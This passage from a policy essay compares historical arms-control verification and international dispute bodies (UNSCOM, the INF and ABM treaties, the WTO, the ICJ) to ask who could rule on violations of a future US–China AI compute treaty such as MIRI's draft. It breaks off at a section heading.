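After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. Resolution 687 assigned the nuclear work to the IAEA and the rest to a new United Nations Special Commission, UNSCOM. Most of UNSCOM's experts were on secondment from their governments, which kept paying them. This quickly brought in people who knew how to build such weapons. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons, and by 1995 its investigators had forced Iraq to admit that it had produced biological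 weapons.

Iraq was hiding documents and equipment, so UNSCOM asked intelligence services for help. The United States provided a U-2 spy plane, and from 1996 a small team intercepted the radio traffic of the security units that seemed to be moving the evidence. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so information that helped the inspectors find hidden files could also help a foreign government locate him.

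In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's remote monitoring system to eavesdrop on Iraq's military without telling UNSCOM. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that the United States and other powers had pushed for inspections that served their own interests, including attempts to trace Saddam.

In December 1998 Richard Butler, UNSCOM's second chairman, reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors left, and American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the security organisations UNSCOM had been studying. Iraq had long obstructed inspectors by accusing them of spying. The accusation was partly true, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in.

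Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) on 17 December 1999. The vote was 11 to 0, with Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstaining. The resolution required UNMOVIC's staff to be "international civil servants", whom Article 100 of the UN Charter bars from taking instructions from any government. The UN paid them out of Iraq's oil revenues. The chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but insisted that UNMOVIC give them no information in return.

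Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years and relented only when the United States was preparing to invade. The threat of force got the inspectors in, and the new staffing rules had little to do with it. The Security Council set the terms for inspections in resolution 1441, which all 15 members supported on 8 November 2002. Blix told the Council in January 2003 that he had 260 staff from 60 countries in Iraq, about 100 of them inspectors. By the time they left in March, they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but they supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range.

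The invasion began on 20 March anyway. One reason is that UNMOVIC never declared Iraq free of banned weapons. Iraq had destroyed much of its arsenal in secret in 1991 and lacked adequate records, so Blix had to report thousands of chemical bombs as unaccounted for. This meant only that the records did not show what had happened to the bombs, but governments that wanted war assumed Iraq still had them. Blix also said in January that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. By 7 March he was reporting better cooperation and asking for months, not years, to finish the remaining tasks.

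A government that is sure of its own intelligence can also explain away almost any number of empty buildings. Suppose it starts out 90 per cent certain that Iraq has hidden weapons, and thinks Iraq hides them so well that inspectors would miss them 80 times in 100. After the inspectors find nothing, its confidence should be

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.88.

If the government had expected inspectors to miss the weapons only 20 per cent of the time, its confidence that Iraq had them would have dropped to 64 per cent. So the inspectors' honesty made little difference to a government that thought Iraq could outwit them.

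The Bush administration also wanted to remove Saddam, and a clean report on his weapons would not have done that. It already had a large army in the Gulf and was reluctant to keep it waiting through the summer.

Other governments did believe Blix, or at least thought he should have more time. The United States, Britain and Spain could not find a majority in the Security Council for a resolution authorising war and gave up seeking one on 17 March. UNMOVIC's findings had deprived the invaders of votes and of the legal authority a resolution would have given them, but did not prevent the invasion. In 2004 the American team that searched Iraq after the invasion reported that it had found no stockpiles and that Iraq had essentially destroyed its chemical arsenal in 1991.

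### Believed by whom?

Inspectors were most persuasive to governments that had no strong stake in the answer. They rarely convinced the accused government or its protectors, and in Iraq they also failed to convince the accuser. Even uncommitted governments often avoided taking sides, as the 34 abstentions in the vote on Syria's suspension suggest.

Physical evidence that inspectors had gathered themselves held up best. Iran could dismiss Israeli documents as forgeries, but it had to allege sabotage to explain the uranium. Employment by an international organisation protected inspectors from accusations of bias less than UNMOVIC's founders might have hoped. The IAEA's staff are international civil servants too, and Iran still calls the agency biased. But such employment can make a charge like the one against UNSCOM less likely to be true, which would partly address B's fear that inspectors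 will take its secrets home to A.

Separating fact-finding from the verdict also helped somewhat. It let inspectors work in Syria before anyone had agreed to name culprits, and it made governments responsible for judging Iran. But the accused still attacked the fact-finders once the facts pointed to a culprit. The separation also let the IAEA's Board delay acting on a finding for months while it waited for diplomacy to work.

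The 2005 finding against Iran led to sanctions because Russia and China were willing to allow them. They were unwilling after the 2025 finding, although it was just as formal and the stockpile was far more dangerous. Punishing the United States or China through the Security Council for a hidden data centre would be even harder, because the accused country could veto the penalty.

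## What replaces a guarantor when the parties are the strongest states?

The Security Council veto reflects a wider limit of the comparison with peace settlements. Most guarantors that researchers have studied were stronger than the parties they held to a deal, but no outside state could force both the United States and China to close a data centre. Other governments could only penalise cheating, for example by refusing to sell chips or chipmaking equipment.

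The findings about who is believed still apply fairly well when the parties are the strongest states. In Kydd's account, the listener considers what a monitor wants and what it knows, and a superpower has the same reasons to do this as a small country. Walter's findings about enforcement apply much less, because no outsider could promise A and B that cheating would leave the cheater worse off.

Without a guarantor, A and B could still punish each other by resuming whatever they gave up. American and Russian negotiators relied on this for decades. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that they normally designed treaties so that either side could absorb a significant violation and still have time to respond.

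Suppose state B gains 2 units of benefit a month by cheating until state A discovers it and responds, and B then loses 12 units when the agreement collapses. B has a net gain only if A takes more than six months to respond. This assumes that B's gain stops when A responds, which is roughly true of a missile that B has to destroy. But B could keep a copy of a trained model after closing the data centre, so A would need to catch the violation during the training run, which might last 100 days.

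### Inspectors at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union at first relied on satellites to check each other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, also let each side send inspectors to the other's bases. The treaty's text (Reagan Library, 1987) allowed each side 20 such visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, 185 in all. Inspectors also made visits outside this quota to watch the missiles being destroyed.

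Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one factory. The Americans went to Votkinsk in the Urals, where the Soviets were still assembling a legal missile, the SS-25, that closely resembled the banned SS-20. The inspectors could not enter the plant. They patrolled the fence, measured large railcars as they left, and could look inside a missile canister of their choice eight times a year. They also had an X-ray machine to measure each missile's second stage, which was only 20 centimetres longer on the SS-25 than on the SS-20.

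In March 1990, Soviet officials sent three missile railcars out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them. The Soviets objected to the safety and operating procedures, and the US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes, and the X-ray machine was running by the end of the month, according to a history of the inspections republished by the Federation of American Scientists.

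Nobody ruled on who had been right at Votkinsk, but both governments had a reason to settle. Soviet inspectors were stationed outside an American rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, and American officials could do to them anything that Soviet officials did to the Americans at Votkinsk.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994 to 2009, also provided for gate monitoring and added short-notice inspections of suspect activities at other sites. An AI agreement could use gate inspectors to count chips entering a data centre, but they would be much less useful for detecting an illegal model leaving it, because B could send the model over a cable.

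### Commissions without a verdict

Each of these treaties had a joint commission where the two governments could raise suspicions. Diplomats, officers and technical experts met in private. START's commission decided by consensus, so the accused government could block any finding against it. *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, a book that defends the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, describes the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission as a forum for discussion that did not judge guilt or innocence.

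The Standing Consultative Commission still settled some disputes. When the United States suspected the Soviet Union of building forbidden missile silos, Soviet officials told the commission that the structures were command centres, and eventually laid out the pieces where American satellites could see them. But Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, complained in 1985 that the commission had never resolved a significant compliance issue and called it an "Orwellian memory-hole".

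A commission can also settle a dispute by agreeing to overlook a violation. START prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007, Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Inspectors were supposed to be able to tell a new type from an old one by sight, but these two were essentially identical. The commission therefore agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher and attach a red-painted box to its container.

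Podvig and Woolf think the United States made a political decision not to pursue the matter, although the RS-24 let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. A court might well have found a violation. As the only two parties, the United States and Russia were free to excuse each other. But if A and B made a similar bargain over a training run, the thirty other parties to their agreement would keep obeying a limit that the two leading powers had privately relaxed.

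### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a large inland radar might help run a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983, American intelligence detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest border. The US representative on the treaty's consultative commission told his Soviet counterpart that the radar was a violation, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

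The Soviet side replied that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Soviet officials knew this was untrue. Vitaly Katayev, one of those officials, wrote in an internal note in December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty. The Soviet Union had apparently chosen the site to save money, because a legal alternative would have required one or two radars in remote north-eastern Siberia.

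The United States had its own motives for accusing the Soviet Union. President Reagan had just announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences that was also incompatible with the treaty, and a Soviet violation helped his administration answer its critics. The CIA reportedly doubted that the radar could direct a missile defence. The charge was true, but other governments had reason to wonder whether the administration was exaggerating the danger.

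Over the next six years, the Soviet Union gradually gave way. In October 1985 it offered to stop construction if the United States abandoned two radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 it let an American congressional delegation visit. The visitors doubted the radar would be much use for tracking objects in space, and Soviet representatives on the commission later had to concede the point. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted construction in October 1987, and in July 1988 his negotiators offered to remove the equipment if the United States accepted a strict reading of the treaty, which would have restricted tests for Reagan's programme.

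The United States insisted that the Soviet Union demolish the radar completely and without conditions. A memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* shows that Reagan's advisers were split in July 1988 over whether to declare a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to abandon the ABM Treaty. A review conference in Geneva broke up on 31 August, and the United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible while the radar stood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

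In September 1989, the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar unconditionally. Its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament on 23 October that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Demolition began in May 1990 (Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

Podvig and Woolf attribute the outcome to clear evidence and the Soviet leadership's wish for further arms control. Anyone could see where the radar was and which way it faced, and US officials had reportedly warned that the Senate might not approve START until the matter was settled. The Russian expert Stefanovich adds in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes* (2020) that Moscow wanted to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty, because US withdrawal would have cleared the way for Reagan's missile defences.

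If the United States had withdrawn from the ABM Treaty in 1984, it would have lost most of this leverage. But leverage did not always favour the better legal argument. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint about the radars in Greenland and Britain had some technical merit. The Soviet Union made no progress with it, though a judge would at least have had to answer it.

The delay did little harm because the radar was an empty shell, years from operation. In six years, B could complete more than twenty training runs of 100 days each.

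### How the INF Treaty and New START ended

INF inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile. The treaty's commission did not formally meet about the accusation until late 2016, more than three years after American diplomats first raised the matter. The United States did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, or publicly describe the violation until November 2018.

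American officials believed that Russia had tested the 9M729 beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then tested it over shorter distances from the mobile launcher it was meant for. A long-range test from a fixed launcher was legal for a missile designed for ships or aircraft, so the case depended on whether both tests involved the same missile, which Russia apparently denied. Russia also accused the United States of deploying land-based missile-defence launchers that could fire banned cruise missiles.

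Podvig and Woolf think the American evidence was convincing. But the United States shared it only with some NATO allies, who agreed with its conclusion, and never released it to Russia or the public. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

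A dispute over a training run would resemble the missile dispute more than the radar dispute, because satellites can show that B has a large data centre but not what its chips have been computing. In the missile dispute, an independent panel with access to the American evidence could have told undecided governments whether to believe it. I doubt that would have saved the INF Treaty, since Russia had long had reservations about it and the Trump administration was sceptical of arms control in general.

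New START, which took effect in February 2011, broke down for reasons that had little to do with cheating. Before the pandemic, the two sides made 18 inspection visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. They paused the visits because of COVID-19, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine.

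Russia and the United States said they would keep to New START's limits on warheads and launchers, but they had lost the inspections that helped them check compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American response.

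A quarrel over Taiwan or trade could end mutual AI inspections even if both states were complying. A joint commission would help little, because either side could block its work by not attending. New START's commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year but had not met since October 2021.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil went further and put their inspectors inside a joint organisation. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) began in July 1991 and, by its own account, has 98 inspectors. It checks that neither country diverts nuclear material to purposes their agreement prohibits. Inspectors from each country inspect the other's facilities. The agency briefs them, issues their equipment and seals, and receives their reports. The IAEA takes part in the inspections under a four-party agreement.

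The Brazilian-Argentine agency says it sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentina and Argentine inspectors to Brazil to keep the results impartial. As in Kydd's first model, Brazil's government can believe a clean report on Argentina from an inspector who shares its interests. Argentina might distrust a Brazilian inspector's accusation, but that inspector's judgment isn't final. The agency, which belongs to both countries, evaluates the inspections, and the IAEA has its own inspectors at the site.

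Several conditions made this possible. The two governments had spent the 1980s improving relations, and their presidents met at Puerto Iguazú in 1985, six years before ABACC began. Both had advanced nuclear programmes, so each had facilities for the other to inspect. They were also wary of the regional nuclear treaty's special inspections, which other members could demand, and a joint agency gave them a more acceptable way to prove their intentions. Neither government appears to have cheated since, so nobody has seen how the agency would handle a serious accusation.

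The United States and China meet few of these conditions. They have begun to talk about AI, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit while Washington had issued no parallel statement. They also have no equivalent of the IAEA to work beside their inspectors. An AI inspector reading training logs might learn how a rival company builds its models, whereas nuclear inspectors spend much of their time accounting for material.

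The two countries' AI industries are also unequal in size. If A had 100 large data centres and B had 20, a quota of 20 visits each per year would let A see all of B's sites but B only a fifth of A's. B could ask for visits in proportion to the number of sites, but A would then have to admit five times as many foreign engineers as B did.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun some of the groundwork for mutual verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to explore how the United States and China might check each other's AI commitments. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

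Rivals without a judge can also limit the agreement to what each can check for itself. War on the Rocks recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and instead signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification. The article suggests starting AI limits with computing resources, because data centres and their power supplies are visible. If A and B agreed only to declare their large data centres, a joint inspection could settle A's complaint about the undeclared building, but the 10^26 limit on training would have to wait for another treaty.

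## Do international courts and panels rule against powerful states?

International judges and arbitrators have ruled against the United States, Russia and China, but getting those countries to obey has been much harder. Even if a court had upheld the Soviet complaint about the American radars, it could not have made the United States demolish them.

### Should judges depend on the parties?

Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, argue that tribunals work best when they depend on the states in dispute. In the purest form of dependence, the two states choose the members after the dispute begins, and the tribunal dissolves once it has ruled. An independent tribunal has permanent judges with fixed terms, and a state may have to appear before them against its will. Arbitrators who want to be hired again must find an outcome both sides can accept, whereas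 judges with secure jobs may follow their own ideals or the interests of other countries, and the losing state may then ignore their ruling.

Posner and Yoo think a losing state complies to keep the option of using tribunals later, since nobody can force it to comply. Suppose a tribunal orders state B to close a data centre worth 10 units to B, and access to the tribunal is worth 1 unit a year. B should then comply only if it expects the tribunal to stay useful for more than ten years.

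Posner and Yoo's best evidence comes from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. The loser complied in 12 of the 14 cases with a known outcome when both states had agreed to submit that particular dispute, in 9 of 15 when an earlier treaty gave the court jurisdiction, and in 4 of 10 when the states had accepted its jurisdiction in general. These numbers are small, and compliance in three more cases would have raised the last rate from 40 to 70 per cent. Posner and Yoo also acknowledge that states may agree to submit mainly their easier disputes.

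Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that a promise is more credible if the state making it cannot control the judge. If one state can expect a lenient tribunal, the other has less reason to rely on its promise. They also object to how Posner and Yoo treated the European Union's court, the European Court of Human Rights and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which all scored high on both independence and effectiveness. Posner and Yoo set the European courts aside because Europe is a political community with its own lawmaking institutions, and argued that the WTO had done no better than the more dependent system it replaced.

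Helfer and Slaughter accept that dependent tribunals may suit disputes between two states, which can retaliate against each other anyway. When an agreement has more parties, a tribunal that tries to please both disputants may harm the others. In their example, a compromise acceptable to both countries in a dispute over migratory fish may leave too few fish in the sea. The American and Russian commission that settled the RS-24 dispute with a red-painted box was likewise free to choose a compromise that suited both countries.

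Some scholars expect states to want independent judges most when a treaty requires large changes in behaviour, as a compute threshold would. Their argument seems the better one for an agreement with some thirty-two parties. They still expect governments to keep some control over the judges, since governments write the rules, provide the money and choose the judges.

### Do judges favour their own countries?

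ICJ judges serve fixed terms but still tend to favour their own countries. Posner and de Figueiredo's *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?* (2004) studied the 56 cases in which the judges had voted on substantive questions. Judges voted for a party about 50 per cent of the time if they had no relationship with it, and 85 to 90 per cent of the time if it was their home state.

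Judges' bias towards their home states may not change many outcomes, because a party without a judge of its own nationality can appoint one for the case, and the two national judges tend to cancel each other out. More worryingly, the study found that the other judges favoured states similar to their own in wealth and political system, though the evidence that military alliances mattered was weak. The published version, *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), again reports strong evidence of bias towards home states and similarly wealthy ones.

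*An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* (Ma and Guo) also found home-state bias in cases from 2005 to 2016. *Decision Making on the World Court* (Dyevre 2025) found that in non-unanimous votes up to January 2023, judges divided along lines similar to their governments' votes in the UN General Assembly. This does not show that governments tell judges how to vote, since a judge and a foreign minister from the same country may simply hold similar views.

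In March 2022 the ICJ voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia ignored the order. Only the Russian and Chinese judges voted against it. National sympathies may well explain their votes, but two votes were too few to change the result.

The European Court of Human Rights looks more impartial. Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) analysed dissents there and found no evidence of systematic cultural or geopolitical bias. It found some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments, but judges from formerly communist countries were more likely to find violations by theirs. The judge from the accused state always takes part, but has only one of seven votes in an ordinary chamber and one of seventeen in the Grand Chamber.

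European judges served renewable six-year terms for much of the period Voeten studied. Since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term. A government can therefore no longer reward a vote with reappointment, though it can still offer the judge a job at home. The two courts also hear different cases. Most applicants to the European court are individuals, so a judge seldom has to choose between an ally and a rival.

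### Arbitrators chosen by the parties

Arbitration uses national loyalty instead of trying to remove it. Usually, each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a neutral chair. Posner and Yoo suggest that governments often know too little about the candidates for chair to recognise a neutral expert, so they rely on their appointee to keep out anyone who favours the other side. An appointee can also make sure the panel understands the government's evidence. If that government loses, it can hear from someone it trusts whether the hearing was fair. Because the two appointees will often disagree, the chair usually decides the case.

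Powerful states have used arbitration more than other states. Of 467 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989, Britain took part in 116 and the United States in 106. The loser complied in 206 of the 220 cases for which Posner and Yoo had information on compliance, or 94 per cent. If the loser failed to comply in all the other cases, the compliance rate would be 44 per cent.

Some of these rulings were expensive. In 1872 a five-member tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage done by Confederate warships that British shipyards had built. Britain paid, although its appointee to the tribunal had dissented.

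The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which began work in 1981 after the hostage crisis in Tehran, has three American members, three Iranians and three from other countries. It has resolved nearly all of about 3,900 claims, awarding more than $2 billion to American claimants and about $1 billion to Iranian ones. Posner and Yoo present it as a success for dependent tribunals. But the United States had frozen Iran's assets and moved some of them into an account at a foreign bank, which paid the American winners from it. That account probably contributed as much to the tribunal's success as the way its members were appointed.

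A state can also refuse to choose an arbitrator. China refused in 2013, when the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, and so gave up its chance to choose someone it trusted. The president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed an arbitrator for China. In July 2016 the five arbitrators unanimously rejected China's claim to historic rights over most of that sea. China called the award null and void, and its officials pointed out that the president who had made the appointments was Japanese.

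### The World Trade Organization

Trade law has come closest to making the strongest states obey. Before 1995, governments had to approve both rulings and retaliation by consensus, so the losing state could block either. Losing states usually let rulings through but nearly always blocked retaliation. The only exception was in 1952, when governments authorized the Netherlands to retaliate against the United States.

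The WTO replaced this with reverse consensus, under which a panel's ruling takes effect unless every member votes to reject it, and the winner is unlikely to do so. The same rule applies to setting up a panel and to authorising retaliation. A government that lost before a panel could appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven members served four-year terms and heard each case in groups of three.

In November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that American steel tariffs were illegal, and President Bush dropped them less than a month later. The European Union had been ready to put retaliatory duties on about $2 billion of American goods. Research by the economist Chad Bown, summarised by Posner and Yoo, suggests that such threats matter more than the tribunal's design. Bown found that trade disputes ended more successfully when the complainant traded enough with the defendant to hurt it by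 retaliating.

Losing governments complied fully in 73 per cent of 41 cases between 1995 and 2000, compared with 54 per cent of 68 cases under the old system from 1980 to 1994. Chance could explain the difference. The figures could also understate the improvement, because governments facing a stronger tribunal may settle the easy cases, leaving the tribunal to rule on the hard ones.

This design did not extend reverse consensus to appointments, and the United States exploited this gap. Members choose Appellate Body judges by ordinary consensus, so a single government can block them. RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* reports that Washington has blocked new appointments since 2017 because it says the judges exceeded their mandate, including in a case that Brazil brought against American cotton subsidies. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained,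 too few to hear an appeal. The Biden administration did not lift the blockade, as Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*.

The United States used its influence over these appointments to shut down the whole body, not just to keep out judges it disliked. Helfer and Slaughter had described such influence by powerful members as a useful check on judges who overreach.

A WTO panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body has no members to hear appeals, so a government that loses can now stall the ruling by appealing. In September 2020 a panel upheld China's complaint about extra American duties on Chinese goods, according to AFP's *WTO faults US over Trump's China tariffs* (2020). The United States appealed the following month. In February 2026 it also appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, in another case brought by China. Kanth (2026),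 in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that the United States blocked the filling of all seven Appellate Body vacancies that same month, for the 95th time.

In September, the United States blocked the selection of WTO Appellate Body members for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. One hundred thirty WTO members support the proposal to restart appointments. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the United States says that nobody has addressed its fundamental concerns.

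Governments still bring cases, and some get results. WTO members have authorised the European Union to retaliate against the United States in a dispute over olives, according to a notice republished by SUFE, *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. On 24 November 2026, Brazil requested a panel on American duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

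China, the European Union and other World Trade Organization members agreed in 2020 to send appeals in their disputes with each other to arbitrators. In July 2025 those arbitrators ruled against China in a patent dispute with the European Union. China has accepted binding appeals on trade, which is some evidence that it does not object to outside judges on principle. The United States has not joined the arrangement.

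### A council of governments and flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Investigators led by the Netherlands concluded that the launcher belonged to a Russian army brigade, but Russia denied this. In March 2022 the Netherlands and Australia brought a case against Russia before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

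The ICAO Council consists of 36 governments and spends most of its time on technical matters such as safety standards. But the Chicago Convention, which governs international civil aviation, also lets it decide disputes, and the states in dispute may not vote. In the case over the downing of Flight MH17, Russia argued that the Council had no jurisdiction. The Council rejected this argument in 2023, and Russia withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024. On 12 May 2025 the Council found that Russia had violated its obligations under the convention, which prohibits using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states.

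The Kremlin dismissed the decision as biased, on the grounds that Russia had not taken part in the investigation. In September 2025 Russia appealed to the ICJ. Under the convention, an appeal suspends the Council's decision until the court rules, so Russia could legally delay any consequences by appealing. Eleven years after the attack, Russia had paid no compensation.

The Council's decision shows that governments sitting as judges will sometimes rule against a nuclear power. The Council's 36 member governments had unusually good evidence, since a Dutch court had already examined much of it and convicted three men in 2022. Russia was also isolated after invading Ukraine, and had lost its own seat on the Council that year. A country with more allies might have fared better on the same evidence.

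### Help before punishment

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, treats most violations as problems to fix. Another party or the treaty's secretariat can report a suspected violation, and a government can report itself. A committee of ten parties examines the case and makes recommendations to the meeting of all the parties, which decides whether to offer help, issue a caution or suspend privileges under the treaty.

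In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Russia objected, but the other parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted a decision that demanded detailed reports, tied foreign aid to Russia's progress and restricted its CFC exports. Donors then paid to close the factories, and production stopped in December 2000, almost five years late.

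This approach works best for a government that wants to comply but can't afford to, and less well against hidden production. From about 2013, atmospheric measurements showed rising emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, although countries were reporting almost no production. In 2019 scientists using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers and emissions fell, but the parties never formally found China in violation.

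An AI agreement could use a similar procedure if a company in B trained an illegal model without the government's knowledge. B could report the company and ask for help instead of hiding what it had found. But offers of help would not persuade B to stop a training run that its government had ordered.

### How powerful states escape

A state can try to escape an unwelcome ruling by rejecting the court's jurisdiction as well as by refusing to comply. In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued it at the ICJ, the United States announced that it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes in Central America. It had promised six months' notice of any such change, so the court went ahead with the case. The United States then withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had violated international law by attacking Nicaragua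 and supporting the Contra rebels. The United States ignored the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

France left the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1970s, after a case about its nuclear tests in the Pacific. Posner and de Figueiredo point out that by 2004 Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council that still accepted this jurisdiction. Weaker states have defied the court too, although they cannot veto enforcement in the Security Council as the permanent members can. Albania did not settle a 1949 British claim until 1992, and Iceland disregarded the court's orders over fishing in the 1970s.

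The United States dropped its steel tariffs, and Britain paid for the damage done by the Confederate warships. In both cases the loser could comply without serious harm and wanted to keep trading or improve relations with the winner. Governments refused to comply when they thought their security or territory was at stake, as in the cases over Nicaragua, the South China Sea and Ukraine. The United States or China would probably see an order to delete its most capable AI model as more like those cases than like a dispute over steel.

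Openly defying a ruling still hurts a state, because other governments can point to the specific ruling it has broken. The United States avoids much of this harm by blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body, since a ruling under appeal is not yet binding. If A could block appointments to an AI tribunal in the same way, B might win its case and still have no binding ruling to show the other parties.

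## Who would rule on violations under the proposed AI agreements?

The most detailed draft of an AI agreement gives the United States and China a veto over each verdict, rather than creating a tribunal whose appointments a state could block. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit whose staff think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. The agreement would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

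Few other proposals specify who would rule on violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, divides AI agreements into rules, an institution that resolves disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms, but covers only the mechanisms. In the July 2026 version of the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues still write that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

### A council of two

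The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the dispute between A and B. It also requires any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

An Executive Council governs the agreement and decides whether a party has broken the rules. It also appoints the Director-General, approves challenge inspections and sets the budget. All of these decisions need consensus, so either of the Council's two initial members, the United States and China, can block any of them. The Council may later admit other members. A Coalition Technical Body collects declarations, coordinates inspections and adjusts technical definitions, and each Council member can veto its decisions too.

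The Director-General heads the Technical Body for four years and can be reappointed once. Removal also takes consensus, so neither power could sack a Director-General on its own over an unwelcome report, but either could refuse a second term. European governments removed that kind of pressure on the judges of their human rights court by limiting them to a single term.

Only Council members pay for the regular budget, and they decide how much each of them pays. The United States or China could therefore delay the next year's budget while the Technical Body was investigating that country's conduct.

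The United States and China would also each use their own intelligence services to verify compliance. The Technical Body would have to pass everything it received to both governments unfiltered. Each government would then hear the results from analysts who share its interests instead of depending on an international official's summary, an arrangement that Kydd's first model supports.

The same rule would discourage people from sharing information with the Technical Body. If A handed over an intercept about B's data centre, the Technical Body would have to give it to B. An engineer in B who reported a secret training run would be in more danger. The draft includes protections for whistleblowers' identities and allows anonymous reports, but B's security service could probably work out who had written a detailed account of a project known to fifty people. Scher and colleagues also want intelligence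 agencies to be confident that sharing information puts their methods at little risk, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on filtering.

The two powers would also make many smaller rulings. Anyone training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. If the Chinese inspector blocked a harmless American model, the American inspector could retaliate against the next Chinese one, much as the inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna could retaliate against each other. A French company would have no inspector to retaliate on its behalf.

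### A accuses B under the draft

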